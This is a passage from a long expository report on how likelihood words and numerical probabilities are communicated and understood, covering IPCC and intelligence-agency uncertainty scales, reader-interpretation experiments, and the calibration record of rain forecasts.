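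Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to describe the extremes of a distribution, with numbers where possible. *Uncertainty* (2022), a book chapter on how the IPCC handles the subject, describes what can go wrong when this isn't done. The fourth assessment report left the rapid flow of polar ice sheets out of its assessment and only noted the omission, so its likelihood words could not warn readers about that possibility.

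### Rules about words

Directive 203 permits two sets of terms, one built around "likely" and the other around "probable". ODNI strongly encourages analysts to stick to one set, and those who mix them must add a disclaimer that the terms indicate the same probability. Without the disclaimer, a reader who sees both "very unlikely" and "highly improbable" may reasonably look for a difference. PHIA's *Common Analytical Standards* (2025) gives British analysts more freedom, allowing other wording if they explain it.

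PHIA objects to sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because "might" implies a judgment without making clear what it is. But PHIA's own Yardstick uses the term "realistic possibility", which breaks Kent's rule against modifying "possible", though the Yardstick defines the term numerically.

The IPCC has the clearest rule for cases where nobody can estimate the odds. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. They should instead describe the evidence and the extent of agreement about it, without giving a likelihood. Kent had used the word "possible", with no modifier, for such cases.

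The guidance also warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggests that each author write down a personal estimate before the discussion. If Kent's Board had done this in 1951, its members would have discovered their disagreement before they settled on a phrase. Another suggestion is to state both sides of a risk, such as the chances of dying and of surviving, so that the choice of side doesn't sway the reader.

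A judgment needs more than an approved likelihood word to be checkable. PHIA wants each judgment to contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. "The government is likely to fall by December" qualifies, but "the government is likely to come under pressure" doesn't, because nobody could tell when it had been wrong. ODNI asks analysts to be clear about the likelihood, timing and nature of an event, partly so that others can assess their accuracy.

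An official vocabulary also gives people grounds to object to words outside it. Government delegates approve each IPCC summary sentence by sentence. *Uncertainty* reports that in 2021 the Saudi delegation opposed the word "dominant" because it wasn't in the IPCC's calibrated language, and repeatedly pressed for statements that could be quantified. German delegates countered that statements of fact didn't need calibrated language. The guidance supports the German position, since it lets authors state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming.

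### Where readers find the key

A scale helps readers only if they can find it. The British Yardstick appears in the intelligence assessments themselves. IPCC authors also explain their terms in their reports, and in the 2013 physical science report the explanation was in a box in the Technical Summary, which GreenFacts reproduces. Someone who read a single sentence from the report in a newspaper would have seen neither the box nor any sign that "likely" had a special meaning.

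Directive 203 contains the American scale but doesn't require analysts to print it in their reports, as the Defense Intelligence Agency once did. The National Weather Service publishes its terms on local offices' websites, but people who hear a forecast on the radio are unlikely to look there.

### Keeping likelihood and confidence apart

All three intelligence standards separate likelihood from analytic confidence. ODNI's directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood. This rules out "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely", which a hurried reader could take to mean almost any probability. The analyst could instead write, "An attack is unlikely. We have high confidence in this judgment because several independent sources support it." However, the directive doesn't define "high", "moderate"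 or "low" confidence.

NATO defines three levels of confidence. High confidence requires good information from several kinds of collection that makes a clear judgment possible. Confidence is moderate if the evidence is open to several interpretations, or is plausible but uncorroborated, and low if the information is fragmentary or comes from dubious sources. NATO analysts also grade each incoming piece of information with a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility, so a B2 report comes from a usually reliable source and is "probably true". The doctrine gives no percentages for "probably", "possibly" and "improbable" in these grades, although it does for "likely".

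British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering three things, which PHIA calls the information base, analytical rigour, and complexity and volatility. The last includes how quickly the situation is changing. The rating therefore covers both how good the evidence is and how long the judgment is likely to last. These can differ, since an analyst may have excellent sources on a ceasefire that could collapse tomorrow. The rating alone doesn't show which is the problem, but an accompanying statement has to describe the source of the remaining uncertainty and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend something similar.

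The IPCC's system works differently. As Mastrandrea and colleagues set it out, authors go through these steps:

1. Rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust.
2. Rate the agreement as low, medium or high.
3. Where the two ratings allow it, combine them into a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high".
4. If the probability can be quantified, give a likelihood.

The ratings for evidence and agreement form a grid of nine cells, and confidence increases as the evidence becomes more robust and agreement increases. The grid doesn't determine the confidence level, so two teams could give the same ratings and still report different levels of confidence.

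IPCC authors usually report either a confidence level or a likelihood. They may omit the confidence level next to a likelihood only if it is "high" or "very high", so an IPCC "unlikely" without a stated confidence level implies at least high confidence. High confidence generally goes with high agreement, yet in experiments by Juanchich and colleagues, "unlikely" made many readers think that scientists disagreed. In an American intelligence report, "unlikely" does not imply high confidence, and analysts have to state their confidence in another sentence.

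Under the guidance, nobody should interpret confidence as a probability. That rule is easy to follow when confidence describes the basis for a separate likelihood, as in intelligence reports. But the IPCC defines confidence as confidence in the validity of a finding. If a report gives "high confidence" that heatwaves will become more frequent but gives no likelihood, readers will want to know how probable that is and will have only the confidence level to judge by. Janzwood reports in *Confident, likely, or both?* that critics find the distinctions between the IPCC's three scales, for evidence and agreement, confidence and likelihood, still unclear.

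### The official case for words

PHIA says it prefers words because most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data, and a number such as 55% could make them seem more precise than they are. This is a reasonable objection to a single number but a weak one to a range such as "about 55–75%", which is how the Yardstick defines "likely". An analyst who wrote the range would claim no more precision than one who wrote the word, and readers wouldn't have to look up the definition.

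The IPCC reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. When there is enough information, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a probability range, such as 90–95%, or a full distribution, without likelihood words. A lack of information among intelligence analysts wouldn't explain the difference, because the IPCC's guidance accepts expert judgment as a basis for probabilities, and analysts have that too.

### Revising the scales

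The former analyst who called for a new scale in The Cipher Brief wants to replace the American scale's seven bands with four, arguing that analysts waste time debating whether something is "likely" or "very likely" and seldom use the official framework anyway. The scale's "unlikely" and "likely" bands are each 25 percentage points wide, and only the two end bands are narrower than ten, so the article's criticism that it demands precision to within five points is mistaken.

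Using fewer bands would reduce accuracy only slightly. If a calibrated analyst's judgments are spread evenly over the scale and readers take each word to mean the middle of its band, the seven American bands add about 0.003 to the Brier score, and four equal bands would add about 0.005. Reading 65% when the analyst means 80% adds more than four times as much as using four bands, so four words that people understood would be better than seven they didn't. The main loss would be at the ends of the scale, where a 2% chance of war and a 20% chance would share a label. Another problem is that one of the proposed terms, for 30–50%, is "possible", which people have disagreed about more than most likelihood words.

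The Cipher Brief's *case for analytic tradecraft reform* argues that the standards are still designed for long written reports, while decision-makers increasingly get intelligence through dashboards and other visual displays. Because a polished display can suggest more certainty than the intelligence supports, the article recommends that displays include uncertainty and confidence, as text already does.

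Neither proposal has changed the official scale. In August 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community website still listed June 2023 as the date of Directive 203's latest revision. The amendments since 2015 cover topics such as annual training and the office that handles complaints about biased analysis, and they did not change the seven bands.

The IPCC used its 2010 guidance for both its fifth and sixth assessments. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), written for a February 2026 workshop as the IPCC prepared for its seventh assessment, still cited the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements. The workshop aimed partly to recommend how systematic reviews could strengthen the IPCC's methods, including its assessment of uncertainty, and the IPCC (2026) announced that the results would guide the next assessment's authors. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty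 guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, including Michael Mastrandrea, the first author of the 2010 note, are working out how to apply the existing rules to evidence on whether climate policies work.

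## Experiments on words, numbers and both together

The IPCC defines "very likely" as a chance of more than 90%, but the definition helps only if readers apply it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether they do, using 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. The volunteers read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, they used a slider to give their best estimate of the probability the IPCC authors intended, and the lowest and highest probabilities those authors could have meant.

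One group saw only the words. Another saw the official scale and could reopen it at any time by clicking a button. The other two groups read the sentences in a dual format, which puts the range next to the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". One saw the official ranges and the other saw narrower ranges within them.

When the text gave no numbers, 53% of best estimates fell outside the official range, and 41% still did when it included them. The table shows the median best estimates.

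| Word | Official range | Median without numbers in the text | Median with numbers in the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |

When the terms appeared without numbers, the median reader didn't distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". If the writer meant 5% by "very unlikely", reading it as 33% adds 0.078 to the expected Brier score, while reading it as 17% adds only 0.014.

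Double negatives may have caused some of this confusion. The researchers had rewritten four sentences to balance the four words, and some of the new versions contained double negatives. In one, it was "very unlikely" that heat waves would not become more frequent. Someone who put the other two "very unlikely" sentences at 5% and misread this one as 90% would average 33%. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same word, so double negatives probably weren't the main cause.

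### The same test in 24 countries

A 2012 follow-up by Budescu, Por and Broomell used a nationally representative US sample. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) quote its results in *Verbal probabilities*. The share of best estimates inside the official ranges was 21% for people who saw only the words and 19% for people who could also consult the scale, so access to the scale made no useful difference. The share was 30% for people who read the dual format.

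In 2014 Budescu and colleagues extended the comparison to 25 samples in 24 countries, covering 17 languages and almost 11,000 responses. Participants read eight IPCC sentences, either with the scale available separately or with the ranges in the text. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) gives the share of best estimates that fell inside the official range for each word.

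| Word | Scale available separately | Ranges in the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |
| Average | 27% | 40% |

The dual format also made interpretations more similar across languages. It helped most with the two extreme words, for which the share of answers inside the stated range roughly doubled. But about two-thirds of the answers for those words still fell outside the range given in the sentence people had just read.

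In every sample, the answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. One possible cause is carelessness, since random errors pull the average towards the middle when the intended value is near either end of the scale. Someone trying to match an intended 95%, for example, can overshoot by only 5 points but can undershoot by 95. People may also start from 50% and not move far enough away from it, and some use 50% to mean "I don't know".

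Budescu told SciDev.Net reporters Verma, Howgego and Padma that readers in the 2014 study may also have let their own judgment of the events influence their answers, as people seem to have done with "probable" snow in October. A reader who doubts that heat waves will become more frequent might answer 60% even after seeing "greater than 90%".

The way the IPCC writes its ranges may add to the problem, and it would be easy to change. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment by Harris and colleagues in which readers' interpretations were less drawn to the middle when the range had two ends, such as "66–100%", than when it had one, such as "> 66%".

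### Four ways of showing the American scale

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the scale in Directive 203, whose ranges don't nest. They recruited 924 members of the public, more than half of them in Australia, and gave them eight sentences from US intelligence reports. One group saw no ranges, a second could click a link to the full scale, and a third could hover over a word to see its range. The last group saw the range in brackets after the word.

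The researchers measured how much each person's range for a word overlapped with the official one. For example, someone might think "very unlikely" means 1–15%, while the official range is 5–20%. The two ranges share 10 percentage points and together span 19, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
| --- | --- | --- |
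| No ranges | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the scale | 39% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the hovering text had little effect, mainly because people didn't use them. Only 47% of the people with the link clicked it, and those who did opened the scale for about two of the eight sentences. In the 2014 climate study, participants had opened the scale only one time in eight. These participants were being asked what the words meant, so someone skimming a report probably checks the scale even less often.

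Readers who saw no ranges did about as well on the American scale as the Illinois volunteers, who could see the ranges, did on the IPCC's, probably because the American ranges are closer to ordinary usage. The median answer for "highly likely" in Kucharski's quiz was 90%, which is inside the American range for "very likely" (80–95%) but at the edge of the IPCC's.

The bracketed format makes the test easy, since a reader who sees "likely (55–80%)" can copy the answer. The 82% is therefore evidence that most people will accept a definition placed in front of them, but not that they would remember it on the next page, where the word might appear without its range.

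### Fitting the scale to its readers

Another approach changes the official ranges to match how readers already interpret the words. Ho and colleagues used answers from about 340 Americans who had given a lowest, highest and best number for each of four IPCC words. They turned these answers into membership functions, which describe how well a word fits each probability, and averaged them. They then set the boundary between neighbouring words at the probability where both fit equally well. This gave ranges of 0–15% for "very unlikely", 15–40% for "unlikely", 40–75% for "likely" and 75–100% for "very likely".

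They then compared the best estimates that British and Australian participants had given for the IPCC sentences with both sets of ranges. Only 27% of the British and 25% of the Australian estimates fell inside the IPCC's ranges, while 50% and 45% fell inside the new ones, although the participants had access to the IPCC's scale and had never seen the new one.

Part of this gain is automatic, because the new range for "very likely" is 25 points wide instead of 10, and a wider range is easier to hit. A scale that let every word mean anything from 0 to 100% would score perfectly but would be useless to readers. The new scale also lets an author call a 45% chance "likely", although the event will probably not happen. Still, a 25-point range adds only about 0.005 to the Brier score, far less than the 0.078 from the Illinois readings of "very unlikely". The more serious problem is that a 76% chance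 and a 99% chance get the same label.

Ho and colleagues also built scales from the ratings of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts and checked them against the ratings of 27 British analysts. They report that these scales, too, were better understood than the official American and British ones. But when Wintle and colleagues built scales from the responses of 809 members of the public, the scales agreed reasonably well with Directive 203, although less well for "likely" and "unlikely". The case for redrawing the ranges is therefore much stronger for the IPCC than for American intelligence.

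### Are the words needed at all?

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested whether the words are needed when numbers are given. The 1,202 participants, from the US and Canada, saw NATO's scale and then read a fictional intelligence assessment about 1,000 displaced civilians. Some read that it was "likely" or "unlikely" that half of the civilians would survive (or die). Others read the word with its range, or only the range, such as "a 60% - 90% chance".

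Among people who had seen the full scale, 40% of those who read only the word gave a best estimate inside NATO's range. This rose to 69% among those who read only the numerical range, and was also 69% among those who read the word and the range together.

People who read only the word gave median answers close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", even though they had seen the definitions moments earlier. Some of them had seen a scale that listed the words in order without any ranges, and their best estimates were about as good as those of people who had seen the ranges. Definitions in a separate table therefore seem to help readers very little.

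More than a third of the people who read only words answered within one percentage point of 50%, compared with 9% of those who read both words and a range and 6% of those who read only the range. About one in nine of the words-only group also gave 50% as both the lowest and highest probability the analyst could have had in mind. Mandel and Irwin suggest that some people can't translate likelihood words into numbers at all.

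A simpler explanation is that the assessment said *half* of the civilians would survive, and people who saw no other quantity in the sentence may well have answered 50%. This would also explain why some people gave no range around their answer. It can't explain the whole result, because numbers still produced better agreement after Mandel and Irwin excluded everyone who had answered about 50%. But the experiment probably exaggerates how badly people understand "likely" in a more ordinary sentence.

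Mandel and Irwin also mention a medical experiment by Knapp and colleagues, in which people overestimated the risk of a treatment when they read a number such as "up to 1 in 10" and overestimated it far more when the number came with the word "common". This is probably because lay people take "common" to mean much more than 10%. NATO's range for "likely", by contrast, includes the number most people would give the word. So using a word and a number together may mislead readers only when the two don't match.

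### Arithmetic with words

Many judgments depend on several uncertain steps. Suppose an attack requires an army to mobilize and then a neighbouring country to let it through. If the chance of mobilization is 70%, and the chance of permission after mobilization is also 70%, the chance of both is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. A reader told only that each step is "likely" may conclude that the attack is likely too. Even a reader who knew that NATO defines "likely" as 60–90% could work out only that the chance of both steps is between 36% and 81%.

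Mandel and Irwin summarize another 2021 experiment, in which Mandel, Dhami and colleagues asked people to average and multiply probabilities. People with better numerical skills gave more accurate and coherent answers when the probabilities were numbers, but not when they were words. The researchers suggest that words don't prompt people to use the arithmetic they know. People also translated the same words inconsistently within a short session, so even a correct method would have given unstable results.

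*Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025) notes that intelligence analysts guess when they combine likelihood words, which makes them less accurate. It examines visual displays as an alternative because intelligence agencies have resisted using numbers.

### Darker and thicker lines

Dhami and colleagues gave 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets three charts, each with 12 people linked by lines to a central point. Participants judged how likely each person was to belong to an insurgent group. One chart labelled each line with a likelihood word. The other two used lines of varying darkness or thickness, without a key.

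When the intended probability rose by 10 points, participants' estimates rose by an average of 8.0 points with words, 7.7 with darkness and 7.2 with thickness. Only the difference between words and thickness was statistically significant. When four of the lines appeared a second time, participants repeated their earlier estimate 84% of the time with words, 63% with darkness and 54% with thickness.

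These figures make the visual displays look more effective than they were. Nobody had told the participants whether a dark line meant a high or a low probability, so the researchers counted either direction as correct. About a fifth of participants read darker lines as less probable, and in a real report they would have suspected the wrong people. A key would prevent this if readers looked at it.

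The words had problems too. The participants, who were reading English as a foreign language, gave "remote chance" a median of 30%, three times their median for "highly unlikely". The British scale puts "remote chance" below "highly unlikely", at no more than about 5%. Individual estimates for "remote chance" ranged from 5% to 65%, perhaps because some readers noticed "chance" and didn't know "remote".

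### False precision and false vagueness

Advocates of words have a reasonable case. Children say "maybe" at about four and a half but don't learn "percent" until about eight, and adults generally find words easier to produce. Authors who would never agree on one number can also accept the same word. Most importantly, as PHIA argues, a vague word seems more honest than a precise number when the evidence is vague.

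Dhami and Mandel (2021), in *Words or numbers?*, argue that intelligence agencies should reconsider their reliance on words to convey probability. They accept that numbers are harder to get from analysts and that readers with poor numerical skills may misunderstand them. But they think training and practice can reduce these problems, whereas the problems with words are inherent.

The experiments support the second half of this argument better than the first. Repeated attempts to fix the meaning of words with a separate scale have mostly failed, but none of these studies trained people to use numbers. Using words also doesn't solve the problem for readers who are bad with numbers. Mandel and Irwin found that less numerate people's interpretations agreed less with NATO's scale, and Wintle and colleagues found the same with the American one.

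The complaint about false precision is weaker against a range such as "between 50 and 75%", provided readers notice how wide it is. The Illinois experiment suggests they do. People thought the authors' probability could lie anywhere in a range about 11 points wide when the text gave a 5-point range for "very likely", and about 23 points wide when it gave the official 10-point range.

Words can also make a judgment sound vaguer than it is, because they add the reader's uncertainty about what the word means to the writer's uncertainty about the event. Without numbers in the text, people's ranges for "very likely" were about 26 percentage points wide, and a quarter of participants put the phrase below 70%. Budescu and colleagues doubt that the climate scientists had such low probabilities in mind when they called it "very likely" that recent Northern Hemisphere temperatures were the highest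 in 500 years.

Ranges have their own problem in the dual format, though. In "likely (60–90%)", the range in brackets defines the word, but a reader could easily take it as the analyst's estimate for this particular event. If the analyst believes the probability is 65%, a reader who takes the middle of the range will understand 75%. That adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score, and the reader doesn't learn that the analyst had a more precise estimate.

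Budescu and colleagues propose letting authors narrow the range when the evidence allows, so one finding might be "likely (66–85%)" and another "likely (80–90%)". This is more informative, but readers can't tell whether a range is the standard definition or a specific estimate. Mandel and Irwin would drop the words, so that every range is an estimate. That seems cleaner, and their results suggest that readers understand the ranges just as well without the words.

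Mandel and Irwin cite work by Dieckmann and colleagues showing that people given the same range imagine different probabilities within it, often ones that suit their existing views, and that adding a best estimate reduces this variation. A phrase such as "about 65%, and probably between 55 and 75%" is clumsy but less ambiguous than the range alone.

### Speaking in words, listening for numbers

Organizations may keep using words because speakers like them. *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, by Juanchich and Sirota, describes a 1993 survey by Wallsten and colleagues in which 45% of people said they usually preferred to express their opinions in words, while 70% preferred to receive other people's opinions in numbers. The same person can hold both preferences, since finding a number takes effort from the speaker but helps the listener.

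Another possible explanation is that speakers want to avoid blame. Erev and Cohen tested this with basketball experts, who should have been vaguer when listeners had money at stake on their predictions, but weren't. Erev, Wallsten and Neal had advisers describe a spinner to three people who were about to bet on it. The advisers used vague words more often when they would profit from the three making different bets. They still used numbers most of the time, which doesn't fit a general preference for words.

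Juanchich and Sirota suspected that the preference for words depends on what the speaker is uncertain about. They interviewed 55 people about the chances of various things, and counted an answer as verbal if it contained no numbers. People used words in 83% of answers about facts they didn't know, such as whether Reynes is a village in France, and in 75% of answers about what someone would do. For dice and cards, they used words only 36% of the time. The overall figure of 65% therefore depends on the mix of questions, and with enough questions about dice, most answers would have contained numbers.

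In a written version with 201 people, the overall share of verbal answers fell to 55%. In a third experiment, 220 people saw a pie chart that showed the exact probability of each event, and only 42% of their answers were verbal. People seem to prefer words largely because they don't want to be more precise than their knowledge allows. Similarly, when Du and colleagues offered people a choice between a word such as "possible" and a numerical range such as "30%–40%", most chose the range.

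Listeners don't all have the same preference either. In Mazur and Hickam's study of patients, 35% wanted to hear about risks in words, 32% wanted numbers, 22% had no preference and 8% wanted both, so a doctor could reasonably ask patients which they prefer.

Speakers' preferences can also change with practice. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit where, from 2004 to 2011, Alan Barnes promoted phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Analysts at first resisted using numbers, especially percentages, which they thought looked like the result of a scientific calculation. Barnes reported that they got used to the numbers and gave more attention to their judgments as a result.

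### From understanding to decisions

In nearly all of these experiments, people estimate what number a writer meant. A more accurate estimate may not lead to a better decision. In the Illinois experiment, putting numbers in the text moved the median estimate for "very unlikely" from 33% to 17%, much closer to the official meaning of below 10%. But the road manager with the 12.5% threshold would send out the lorries at either figure, and would not at a probability below 10%. The same improvement would change the decision of someone with a threshold of 25%.

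Juanchich and Sirota cite a little evidence on reactions closer to a decision. In one study, people trusted a doctor more after hearing their cancer risk as a number. In another, people were more willing to follow a treatment after reading its side effects as numbers. Whether these effects are improvements depends on whether the doctor is right and the treatment is worth the risk.

The choice of participants is another limitation. Most were students, online volunteers or members of survey panels, who had no stake in the climate or in NATO's operations. The studies with intelligence analysts tested the people who write assessments more than the people who act on them, and Dhami and colleagues say they had no access to policymakers. Wark surveyed policy officers, but asked them what the words meant, not what they would do.

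## The record of weather services

Since 1965 the US National Weather Service (then called the Weather Bureau) has told the public the chance of rain as a percentage. These forecasts form a long record of stated probabilities that anyone can compare with what happened, which experiments with imaginary forecasts can't provide.

The Bureau's office in Roswell, New Mexico, issued percentages for the Pecos Valley as early as 1920, before the programme began, according to Stallard's *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*. Stallard, who worked at the Philadelphia office, complained, as Kent did, that people used the same word for different probabilities. Some forecasters wrote "chance" when they thought rain had a 50% probability, and others when they thought it had less than 20%.

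In *Some Notes on Probability Forecasting*, Diemer (1965) argued to the Bureau's forecasters in the western states that they should give probabilities as numbers. Suppose a forecaster's "no rain" forecasts are right 95% of the time and their "rain" forecasts 60%. That forecaster is already sorting days into two groups, with a 5% and a 60% chance of rain, and has no reason to use only two. Forecasters also had private thresholds. One would forecast snow at the slightest possibility, while another wanted strong evidence first. Diemer thought neither should make that decision for users with different needs.

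The main worry was that the public wouldn't understand percentages. Diemer expected that a small minority would always want the forecaster to decide for them, but reported that most people had accepted percentages where offices had introduced them properly. Seattle already used them in all its local forecasts, and San Francisco used them in its winter ones.

The percentage is the chance of measurable rain at a given point, where "measurable" means at least 0.01 inch (or the equivalent in melted snow), as Winkler and Murphy (1975) explain in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*. These details affect how accurate a forecast appears. Over five months in 1964–65, Stallard's office checked one set of forecasts in two ways. The forecasts gave an average chance of 17%. The gauge at Philadelphia's airport recorded measurable rain 14% of the time, so the forecasts looked slightly too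 wet. A network of ten stations, which also counted a trace of rain if it lasted over an hour, recorded rain 22% of the time, so the same forecasts looked too dry.

### How often it rained

The Philadelphia office tested its forecasters from February 1963 to January 1965. The table gives Stallard's results for two forecast periods, timed from the weather map the forecaster used. Some counts include half a forecast because forecasts of 15% and 25% are split equally between the neighbouring rows.

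| Stated chance of rain | Forecasts for 12–24 hours ahead | How often it rained | Forecasts for 24–36 hours ahead | How often it rained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 90% | 18 | 89% | none | |
| 90% | 41 | 83% | 15 | 80% |
| 80% | 35 | 80% | 19 | 84% |
| 70% | 32 | 69% | 29 | 69% |
| 60% | 61 | 61% | 70 | 50% |
| 50% | 23 | 52% | 24 | 54% |
| 40% | 49 | 37% | 55 | 44% |
| 30% | 67.5 | 33% | 70 | 34% |
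| 20% | 157 | 19% | 196.5 | 25% |
| 10% | 197.5 | 10% | 303.5 | 11% |
| Under 10% | 781 | 3% | 680 | 5% |

In the earlier period, the forecasters were about as well calibrated as anyone could be. Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score gives a reliability penalty of about 0.0003, whereas even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.001 by chance with groups of these sizes. Resolution was 0.058 and uncertainty 0.147, for a Brier score of 0.09. The forecasters therefore had almost nothing to gain from adjusting their percentages, but they could have done much better at telling wet days from dry ones.

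The forecasters did worse when predicting 36–48 hours ahead. It rained about a third of the time whether they said 30%, 40% or 50%, though these three groups contained only 92 forecasts in total. Stallard suggested that public forecasts for that period use steps of 20 percentage points instead of ten. This seems a sensible way to choose the number of categories, because it depends on which probabilities forecasters can distinguish.

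Later studies found much the same pattern. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), Murphy and Winkler concluded that forecasters could reliably state probabilities for both precipitation and temperature. Their *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* (1992) found the Weather Service's rain probabilities relatively well calibrated but somewhat lacking in resolution.

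In a much larger check, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) compared 1.4 million Weather Service forecasts from 2008–10 with observations at 734 stations. The forecast percentages were slightly low. In the warm half of the year, the average forecast for the next day was 18.9%, and it rained 22.0% of the time. The website didn't show a 0% chance and rarely showed 10%, so part of this gap may come from the researchers counting every blank as 0%. Rounding also seems to have contributed, since "40%" appeared to cover everything from 40 to 50%.

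These calibration errors lowered the forecasts' skill score by only about a tenth as much as resolution raised it. In the cool half of the year, the next-day forecasts had a skill score of 0.47 and the three-day forecasts 0.33, relative to always forecasting the average frequency of rain.

Bickel and colleagues also examined CustomWeather, a company that forecasts the chance of rain in steps of one percentage point. In its forecasts up to six days ahead, rain was usually more frequent after each percentage than after the one just below it. Even single percentage points therefore carried some information about rain, although intelligence agencies worry that a figure such as 55% implies too much precision.

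### When 20% meant 5.5%

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, collected 169,163 online forecasts that The Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, made for 42 American cities between November 2004 and January 2006. The broadcaster's same-day forecasts of 40% to 90% were well calibrated. But on the 4,930 occasions when it gave a 20% chance of rain that day, it rained only 5.5% of the time.

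Saying 20% when the chance is 5.5% adds 0.021 to the expected Brier score, almost as much as hearing 65% when the forecaster meant 80%. Anyone who takes precautions above a 12.5% chance, like the road manager in the earlier example, would also take them on these forecasts, even though a 5.5% chance doesn't justify them.

Bickel and Kim suggest that the cause was the way the company's forecasters edited forecasts. Forecasters changed the description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the percentage itself. A program then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying weather variables that would fit the new description. The program's cutoff for a dry forecast was 29%, and it seems to have treated all chances below that as nearly equivalent. Commercial incentives may also have contributed, since people who get soaked after hearing "5%" may blame the forecaster,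 while few complain about carrying an umbrella they didn't need. The study provides no direct evidence of this, however.

There is better evidence that concern about appearances distorted the forecasts of 50%. The Weather Channel deliberately avoided that number because it believed people would take it to mean that the forecaster didn't know. But it rained in only about a fifth of the forecast periods, so a 50% forecast meant that rain was much more likely than usual. The company's forecasts for eight and nine days ahead, which came straight from computers, often gave 60% instead. Bickel and colleagues combined forecasts for one to nine days ahead in the Southeast and found that it rained 66% of the time after a forecast of 50% and only 48% of the time after a forecast of 60%.

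The overstatement of small chances had become less obvious by 2008–10. After forecasts of 20%, it rained 17% of the time in the Southeast, 18% in the central states, 16% in California and Nevada and 14% in the upper Midwest. These figures exclude same-day forecasts, which had produced the 5.5%, so they don't show whether the company had fixed its worst error. For next-day forecasts, the average overstatement in the warm half of the year fell from 6.4 percentage points in the first study to 0.6 in the second, but in the cool half it rose from 1.4 to 3.2.

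### Why rain is a good subject for practice

Rain forecasters get many chances to learn from their mistakes. The Philadelphia forecasters assigned probabilities four times a day and found out within about two days whether each forecast period had been wet or dry. The office accumulated 500 forecasts for a single period in about eight months, enough to detect fairly small errors. The events were also similar enough that forecasters could apply what they learned from an error in one forecast to the next.

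Forecasters also had help from statistical methods. Diemer quotes Frederick Sanders, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who thought these methods should give the forecaster a starting probability to refine with other information. Sanders's students made reliable forecasts after only a few weeks with weather data, which suggests that long experience isn't essential if the guidance is good.

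The Weather Channel's forecasts show how unedited output from the computers of the time could go wrong. Its forecasters rarely changed the output for more than six days ahead, and in the first study the forecasts for eight and nine days ahead scored worse than always stating the average frequency of rain. The difficulty of predicting weather that far ahead should reduce the forecasts' resolution, but not their calibration.

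Scoring gave forecasters a reason to report what they believed. Diemer assured the western forecasters that they couldn't "beat" the Brier score by giving percentages that differed from their beliefs. The Weather Service also published its results. In *National Weather Service Public Forecast Verification Summary April 1973 to March 1978*, Cooley, Zbar and colleagues reported gradual improvements in temperature and precipitation forecasts from both local offices and the national centre. The effect of the scoring is hard to isolate, because forecasters also had frequent practice, quick feedback and computer guidance.

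A public record also makes it possible to judge new forecasting methods, such as AI models for hurricanes. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, and Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths well in that year's season. The centre now ranks it among its best tools, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). Accurate path forecasts do not establish that the model's probabilities are calibrated.

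### What people think "30%" means

A calibrated percentage can still mislead someone who doesn't know what it is a percentage of. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. New York was the only city where a majority chose the standard interpretation, that it rains on three out of ten days with weather like this. People in the four European cities considered this the least appropriate answer. Their first choice was that it would rain 30% of the time, and their second was that it would rain in 30% of the area.

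Both of these readings imply that it will certainly rain somewhere. Someone planning a day-long picnic who thinks it will rain for 30% of the time would expect to get wet, though there is a 70% chance of staying dry. The area reading does less harm, because under it a point chosen at random still has a 30% chance of rain.

*Communicating Probability Forecasts* (Mylne, 2023), a review for Britain's Met Office, describes two studies of how people understand chance-of-rain forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found in 1980 that people understood "30% chance" but had trouble identifying the event it referred to. In 2019, Juanchich and Sirota argued that earlier surveys had made the correct answer too cumbersome. When they offered "30% of simulations predict rain in the forecast area" as the correct answer, the vast majority of people chose it. The wording of the options therefore affects the result,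 but this doesn't quite show that people know the official definition, because a simulation could predict rain somewhere in the area without predicting it at a particular place in it.

A forecaster can easily prevent confusion about time and place by saying "a 30% chance that it will rain where you are between noon and six". Saying only "a chance of rain" would leave the time and place unclear and make the probability unclear too.

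### Do probabilities help people decide?

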